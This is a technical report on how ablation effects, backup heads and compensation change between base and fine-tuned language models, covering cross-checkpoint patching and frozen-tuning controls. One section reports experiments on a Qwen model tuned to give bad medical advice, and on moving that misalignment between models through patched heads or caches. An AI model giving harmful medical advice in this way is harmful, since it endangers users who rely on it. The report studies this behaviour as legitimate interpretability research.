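Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these terms in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object sentences, using altered prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, while ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, so the interaction was −2.28. The ablation effect was about a ninth of the effect the head has when the rest of the model lacks the clean prompt's information.

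Self-repair can produce a negative interaction like this one, but the interaction includes every way in which the head's effect depends on the rest of the model, so it is not a measure of self-repair. For example, the S-inhibition heads had positive interactions because they depend on other heads to turn their signal into an answer.

Joint ablation traces the interaction to particular heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the damage from ablating each head changed when the name mover heads were also ablated.

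| Head | Damage in intact model | Damage without name movers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, backup | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 11.2, backup | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 |

Heads 11.2 and 10.7 went from hurting the answer to helping it. Each head's squared effect on the logit difference fell, so a score that ignores sign could rank these heads low even though their effects changed greatly.

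Three other documented backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had almost no growth, although they attend and copy much like name movers. This complicates the AUC results, which treat all eight documented heads as correct answers. The disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects after ablating the name movers, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects, which include the responses of later heads. Gong and colleagues also replaced the ablated outputs with zeros instead of outputs from altered prompts. A claim that fine-tuning created or removed a backup should therefore hold under more than one of these measurements.

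Interactions can change between checkpoints even when the later computation stays the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction depends on how far the altered prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the rest of the stream at that point, and how curved the later computation is between the two. If fine-tuning makes both movements 1.5 times as large and the average curvature along them stays the same, the interaction becomes 2.25 times as large. If the later computation is linear over that range, the interaction is zero however large the movements are.

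Closely matched prompts usually keep interactions small. In GPT-2 small, the ablation and restoration tests ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the altered prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For indirect-object sentences, the correlation was 0.919 with the names swapped and 0.509 with three unrelated names. But close matching can hide heads: with the names swapped, both prompts still repeat a name, and all four induction heads dropped out of the 26 highest-ranked heads.

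### One ablation, two doses

The ablations so far removed the primary heads completely. Gong and colleagues also scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%. The average damage from ablating a documented backup rose by about 0.014 logits per step, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them fully removed. This steady increase is in line with the roughly linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues found by varying the dose.

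When zero ablation is a different dose in each checkpoint, it also releases different amounts of compensation. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a prompt and its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the prompt's own. Setting the neuron to any value v gives the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

with λ = 1 as the clean value, as before. Suppose fine-tuning keeps m at 0.5 but widens Δ from 2 to 4, and changes nothing downstream. A later counterweight has slope γ, the change in its contribution per unit of λ.

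| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation, m − Δ/2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Dose under zero ablation | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slope γ of the counterweight | −1 | −2 |
| Compensation released, γ(λ − 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Size of slope per unit of activation, 2\|γ\|/Δ | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation causes three times as much compensation in the tuned model as in the base model, even though the counterweight's weights are the same in both. The neuron's clean activation is three times as far from zero in the tuned model, so ablation changes it by three times as much. The slope doubles because one unit of λ now changes the activation by twice as much.

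Researchers should therefore report both slopes. The slope per unit of λ measures how strongly the counterweight responds to the signal that separates the two prompts. The slope per unit of activation shows whether the response itself has changed. If only the slope per unit of λ differs between checkpoints, as in this example, the likely cause is a stronger upstream signal.

The repair fraction is also unaffected here, but only while responses stay linear. If the neuron directly contributes 2 logits per unit of its distance from zero, its direct effect under this ablation is 1 logit in the base model and 3 in the tuned one. The released compensation is half the direct effect in each model.

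Using both prompts in each pair reduces the imbalance. On the partner prompt, the neuron's activation is 1.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the tuned model, so zero ablation releases 1.5 and 2.5 logits of compensation, respectively. Averaged over the pair, compensation is 1.0 logits in the base model and 2.0 in the tuned model. The tuned model still compensates twice as much because its signal is twice as large, but averaging removes the extra difference caused by the position of zero.

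### Choosing equal doses

Other replacements also give uneven doses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation would give the two name movers they studied in GPT-2 small. The typical dose was close to 0 for both heads, but doses fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of sentence pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. In the true-or-false task, doses reached an absolute value of 5.1.

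The dose also depends on which prompts go into the mean. If a fraction f of them has the same answer as the tested prompt, the average dose is about 2f − 1. A balanced set gives 0, but a set in which 70% of prompts share one answer gives 0.4 for prompts with that answer and −0.4 for the others. The two checkpoints could therefore get different doses if each checkpoint's mean includes only the prompts it answers correctly.

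Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts is uneven in another way. A replacement from a prompt with the same answer barely changes the signal, while one from a prompt with the opposite answer reverses it, so the average dose is near 0 but few prompts receive that dose.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing λ and computing the replacement separately for each prompt and checkpoint. Equal values of λ remove the same share of the signal in both. To give the neuron a signal of the same absolute size instead, they can set

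λ(tuned) = λ(base) × Δ(base) / Δ(tuned)

In the example, λ = 0.5 in the tuned model gives the same difference between the two prompts as λ = 1 in the base model. With that setting, researchers can check whether the stronger signal alone explains why counterweights restored smaller shares after instruction tuning. If the shares still differ when the signals are equally large, the downstream units have probably changed.

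Activations may not be comparable between the base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning could halve a neuron's activation and double its output weights, leaving what it writes to the residual stream unchanged. Multiplying the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector corrects for this, but not for a change in the vector's direction. An attention head has no single activation, so the researcher must choose a direction in its output to measure.

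Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that backups might switch on at a threshold in other settings, so each checkpoint needs testing at several doses between 1 and −1.

### Cost and the choice of primary heads

Joint ablation is practical for heads. Scoring N candidates takes 2N + 2 runs over the prompts, because each candidate must be ablated with and without the primary set. On one GPU with 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues needed 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing a base and a fine-tuned model doubles these times. At the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, one layer of 11,008 neurons would take about an hour per checkpoint, and each extra dose adds another set of joint ablations.

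Researchers could use gradients to choose candidates and then ablate only those. In GPT-2 small, the difference between AtP\* scores computed before and after removing the name movers gave an AUC of 0.938, which is nearly as good as full ablation and needs far fewer runs.

Separating every interaction takes much more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that an exact analysis is impractical for current models. Joint ablation avoids this by measuring only the total interaction with one chosen set, so the choice of set is important.

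Leaving heads out of the primary set harms the method less than including unrelated ones. With only one of the three name movers removed, the AUC was still 0.94. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Fine-tuning can also change which heads are primary, as it did with head 10.10 when Chhabra and colleagues tuned GPT-2 small. If researchers ablate only the original name movers, head 10.10 remains a candidate backup in both checkpoints, but its contribution may grow only slightly in the tuned model because it already matters there. If they also ablate head 10.10, they can look for its backups in the tuned model, but in the base model they will have removed a documented backup before the search begins.

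Neither the base model's set of primary heads nor the tuned model's is right for both checkpoints. Researchers can run both checkpoints with each set and report the two results separately. If a unit's growth changes in the same direction under both sets, the change is unlikely to come from the choice of primary heads.

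## Exchanging or freezing parts of the two checkpoints

The methods so far involve intervening in each checkpoint separately and comparing the results. Because a base model and its tuned version have matching components, researchers can also copy a component's output from one into the other to test whether the two models' later layers respond differently to the same signal. They can also freeze part of the model during tuning to limit what changes.

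### Copying head outputs into the base model

Ordinary patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt in the same model. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching in 2024, which keeps the prompt the same and takes the replacement output from another model. Chhabra and colleagues did the same with attention patterns in GPT-2 small.

Each prompt in Prakash and colleagues' task describes seven boxes with one object in each, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven. Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations, scored 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both tuned on arithmetic, scored 82%, although their training data did not include the task.

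The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads in four groups. The first three groups find the position of the correct object and pass it to the end of the prompt. The last group, the Value Fetcher heads, looks up the object at that position and writes the answer. With every other head mean-ablated, these 72 heads scored 66% in Llama, 65% in Vicuna, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat. A new search in Goat found a larger circuit of 175 heads, including about three quarters of the original 72.

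Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat and FLoat into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position improved Llama's accuracy considerably, and copying those of the Value Fetcher heads raised it to the level of the tuned models.

The Value Fetcher heads come last, though, so their output reflects any improvement in the earlier steps, and copying it is close to copying the answer. The result shows where the improvement takes effect, which may not be where tuning changed the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes copying weights as well as activations.

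Another of their results suggests that counterweights may be involved. When only the 175 heads of the Goat circuit were active, Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, while Goat's hardly changed, at 81%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 16 points to 4. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama has heads outside the circuit that work against the right answer. If so, tuning may have improved Goat partly by weakening those heads. However, they selected the circuit's heads for working well in Goat, which could also explain why Goat loses so little.

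### The receiving model still compensates

The later layers of the receiving model can compensate for a copied output as they would for an ablation. If the copied output promotes a name more strongly, for example, copy suppression heads will suppress that name more and backup heads may contribute less. Even the output of a head in the last layer passes through the receiving model's final normalisation.

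Suppose a head in the tuned model adds 2 logits more to the right answer than the same head in the base model. If the base model offsets 80% of any change in this head's output, copying the tuned output into the base model raises the logit difference by only 0.4. If the tuned model offsets 20%, copying the base output into the tuned model lowers its logit difference by 1.6. The exchange then appears four times as effective in the tuned model as in the base model, although both experiments swap the same two outputs.

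Researchers can check for this by computing the direct effect of the copied output using the receiving model's output weights and normalisation scale. In the example, the direct change is 2 logits in both directions, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.6 must come from the later layers. Freezing those layers at their clean outputs gives the same information.

The copied outputs improved the base model despite compensation, so compensation does not undermine Prakash and colleagues' main result. It is a bigger concern when copying a group of heads has little effect, because the receiving model may have offset a real improvement.

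### A repair that seems to work in one direction

An exploratory 2026 experiment by a single researcher seems to show an asymmetry of this kind. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher searched for components whose outputs made the safe option in multiple-choice questions more likely when copied from the original model into the tuned one. The search ended with 17 attention heads. When their outputs were copied, a language model judge rated 27 of the tuned model's 36 written answers as safe, compared with 3 without the copying and 30 for the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of components found by a similar search raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

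The researcher reports that the reverse is not true and that the original model resists corruption. But the reverse test added a single direction, computed from the average difference between the two models' internal states, to the original model's residual stream. It did not copy the 17 heads from the tuned model. The table shows the ratings on 15 questions.

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
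| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Adding the direction reduced the original model's safe answers by five, and removing it increased the tuned model's by five. The effects were asymmetric only for unsafe answers, which fell by seven in one test and rose by two in the other. This is weak evidence because it comes from 15 questions and one tuning run per model.

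Several explanations remain open even if the asymmetry is real. The researcher chose the 17 heads for their ability to repair the tuned model, and searching for heads that corrupt the original model might select different ones. The original model's later layers might also offset the added signal more strongly than the tuned model's layers offset its removal. The researcher favours another explanation, that tuning left the safe behaviour intact and only outweighed it. On this account, patching can restore that behaviour in the tuned model, but no small set of components would corrupt the original if transferred into it.

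The bad advice might also depend on several changes at once. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this case as an AND gate, where removing either input stops the behaviour but supplying only one does not start it. An exchange between the two checkpoints would then work in only one direction, even without compensation.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the stored keys and values through which attention heads read earlier tokens, in both directions between the two checkpoints, using three models tuned on 12 behaviours. Most results were symmetric. Habits such as always replying in German usually depended on the cache in both directions, while skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly depended on the weights of the model generating the answer.

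Loos and Eberle's results for bad medical advice suggest that exchanges can also make a model misaligned. The tuned Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model never did. The original model's rate rose to 4.8% when it used the tuned model's cache for the whole text. When they instead copied the cache for every prompt token except the last, the tuned Qwen model needed its own cache to show the behaviour, but that cache was not enough to produce it in the original model. An exchange that has an effect in only one direction may therefore have left out something necessary.

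### Crossing heads and later layers

Exchanges can also split a change in ablation damage into a part due to the head's output and a part due to what comes after it. Let T(i, j) be the damage from ablating a head when its output comes from checkpoint i and the downstream weights come from checkpoint j. A researcher can measure it in three steps:

1. Run checkpoint i on the prompt and store the head's clean output. Compute its replacement from i as well, for example as an average over the same set of prompts.
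2. Run checkpoint j on the same prompt twice, once with i's clean output in the head's place and once with i's replacement.
3. Subtract the second logit difference from the first.

When i and j are the same checkpoint, this is an ordinary ablation. With A for the base model and B for the tuned one, there are four values. T_BA, for instance, combines the tuned head's output with the base model's later layers. The two parts of the change are

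head's part = ½[(T_BA − T_AA) + (T_BB − T_AB)]

downstream part = ½[(T_AB − T_AA) + (T_BB − T_BA)]

When the two are added, T_AB and T_BA cancel and the sum is T_BB − T_AA, the whole change in damage.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the head's direct effect from 2 logits to 6. The base model's later layers compensate for 1.0 logit when the weaker output is removed and only 1.5 logits when the stronger one is, because their response levels off. The tuned model's later layers compensate for 1.2 and 2.0 logits, respectively.

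| Damage | Base later layers | Tuned later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base head output | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tuned head output | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The ablation damage rises by 3.0 logits, from 1.0 to 4.0. The change in the head contributes ½(3.5 + 3.2) = 3.35 logits, and the change in the downstream layers contributes ½(−0.2 − 0.5) = −0.35. Tuning has made the later layers compensate more for the loss of the head's output, whether that output comes from the base or the tuned model.

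The repair fraction suggests the opposite, because it falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The earlier split by repair fractions would attribute 2.33 logits of the change to the head and 0.67 to weaker compensation. The two methods agree when later layers compensate for a fixed share of what the head writes, but here that share depends on the size of the signal. Crossed runs could also show whether instruction tuning changed the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied or only the signal reaching them.

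In these runs, everything except the head's output comes from checkpoint j, including the layers before the head. Those earlier layers affect the residual stream to which the head's output is added, so the downstream part can include some of their influence. A researcher can avoid this by passing i's entire residual stream to j's later layers, but the first part then covers every change before that point, not just changes in the head.

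### Exchanges of whole layers

The crossed design follows from the definition of damage, but no published study seems to have used it to ablate a single head. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest. It combined the internal state from either checkpoint's earlier layers with either checkpoint's late layers, but ablated nothing. The score was the logit of the tuned model's top token minus that of the base model's top token, at the first position where those tokens differed.

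Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching to the tuned late layers raised the score by an average of 0.76 logits when they received the base model's state and 2.44 when they received the tuned model's. The averaging formula would attribute 1.60 logits to the late layers, which matches neither case. The difference between the two effects, 1.68 logits, is an interaction, and researchers should report it along with the two parts. The interaction was close to zero for OpenMath2, a mathematics model tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou tested it on mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits on the base model's state and 3.28 on the tuned model's.

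In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and asked the combined models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The table gives his results for textbook summaries in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The scores measure how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to label human texts as AI and AI texts as human.

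| Separation score | Base upper layers | Tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 layers from base | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from tuned | −0.50 | −0.04 |

For these scores, the crossed formulas assign −0.78 to the lower layers and +0.31 to the upper ones, for a total change of −0.47. The tuned lower layers made the judgment worse, and the tuned upper layers partly offset this. The apparent compensation is uncertain, because one combined model scored lower than either original, and Laubrock notes that small disturbances can reorder the texts when a model is close to chance.

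In one of his exchanges on short chat messages, replacing the tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's undid the effect of tuning. Putting the first eight tuned layers into the base model did not produce the effect; that took 16 tuned layers.

### When the models encode information differently

The main objection to all these exchanges is that the two checkpoints may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. The later layers of one model might then be unable to use the output of a head taken from the other.

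In the worst case, neither model can use the other's output, and both T_AB and T_BA are zero. The two formulas then each give ½(T_BB − T_AA), half the total change, whatever tuning did. In the example at the start of the report, damage falls from 1.5 to 0.6 logits only because compensation increases. The crossed design would wrongly assign −0.45 to the head and −0.45 to the later layers. An even split with very little damage in the mixed runs is therefore a warning sign.

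Zhou tested for a mismatch by finding the rotation or reflection that best aligned the two models' internal states. He fitted it on half of the prompts and applied it before the exchange on the other half. The average interaction rose only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. This rules out a single rotation of the whole space as the explanation, though fine-tuning could still have changed how particular kinds of information are encoded.

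The same check would work for a single head if researchers fit the rotation to the whole residual stream on unrelated text. A rotation fitted to the head's own output on the task might remove the change they want to measure. They should also allow only rotations and reflections, since a map that can rescale could cancel a real increase in the output's strength.

Some common similarity measures cannot show whether two models use the same directions. Laubrock used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same set of texts but ignores rotations, so models that use different directions can still score a perfect 1. His control task is more informative. He exchanged the same layers while the models judged whether factual statements were true, an ability that tuning had barely changed, and all the combined models stayed within or very close to the range of the two originals.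 The equivalent control for a single head is to exchange a nearby head whose output and ablation damage did not change with tuning, and to check that the mixed runs give the same damage as the ordinary ones.

A failed exchange may also mean that the researcher copied the wrong part of the signal. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying the tuned model's activations within a chosen plane raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along the few directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. The base model could evidently use the tuned model's signal, but most of the useful part lay outside the chosen plane.

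### Tuning with the head frozen

Another approach avoids the encoding problem by fine-tuning a copy of the base model with the weights of the head and everything upstream frozen. On any given prompt, the head then receives the same input and writes the same output in both checkpoints. Its average output is also the same, so mean ablation removes the same signal from both, and any change in damage must arise downstream.

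The unembedding and the final normalisation weights also need to stay frozen, so that only the normalisation scale can alter the head's direct effect. In GPT-2 the embedding and the unembedding are the same matrix, so freezing one freezes the other. Before ablating anything, it is also worth confirming that the head's stored outputs match exactly.

This gives a control with a known answer: the head's part of the change is zero, so any analysis that attributes some of the change to the head is wrong. The control also shows how often an ordinary comparison of ablation effects would suggest a change in a head whose output was identical. Like the crossed design, it follows from the definitions, and nobody seems to have published it as a test of ablation comparisons.

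A second control reverses this by training only the head. The downstream weights are then identical in both checkpoints, so the downstream part of the crossed design should be zero. The repair fraction may still change if the later layers' response levels off.

The frozen-upstream control shows what changes in later layers can do to the damage. Their effect may differ in ordinary tuning, because training with the early layers frozen may put more of the change into the later ones. Laubrock's results suggest that this could matter. In OLMo 2, the first six tuned layers were enough to lower the base model's score on textbook summaries to about that of the fully tuned model, so ordinary tuning had changed something important in those layers. For a fair comparison, the frozen and ordinary runs should reach a similar clean logit difference on the task.

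For a late head, a change in damage under this control means compensation has changed, apart from any effect of the normalisation scale. For an earlier head, later components may also have learned to use its output differently. Distinguishing these two explanations would still require joint ablation or selective freezing.

### Repeating the tuning run

Two tuning runs with the same data can give different results because the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights are random. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON, one model from ordinary instructions and the other from made-up codes. Zhou repeated this with three random seeds for each of two base models. The codes increased the interaction between earlier and late layers every time, but the size of the increase varied by seed. In Qwen3-4B it was 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1 logits.

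Those three increases average 5.6 logits, with a standard error of about 2.0. Most of this uncertainty comes from differences between runs, so testing each run on more than the 468 examples Zhou used would do little to reduce it. A study of ablation damage should likewise repeat both the ordinary and the frozen tuning with several seeds, and treat each run as one observation.

Suppose ordinary tuning lowers the damage from ablating a head by 0.9 logits on average over five seeds, and tuning with the head and everything upstream frozen lowers it by 0.8. Changes in later layers would then be enough to explain most of the drop. If the frozen runs lowered it by only 0.1, the drop would probably depend on changes in the head or upstream of it. Most published models come from a single tuning run of their base model, so comparing ablation effects between the two describes that pair and cannot show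 how the same training would usually turn out.
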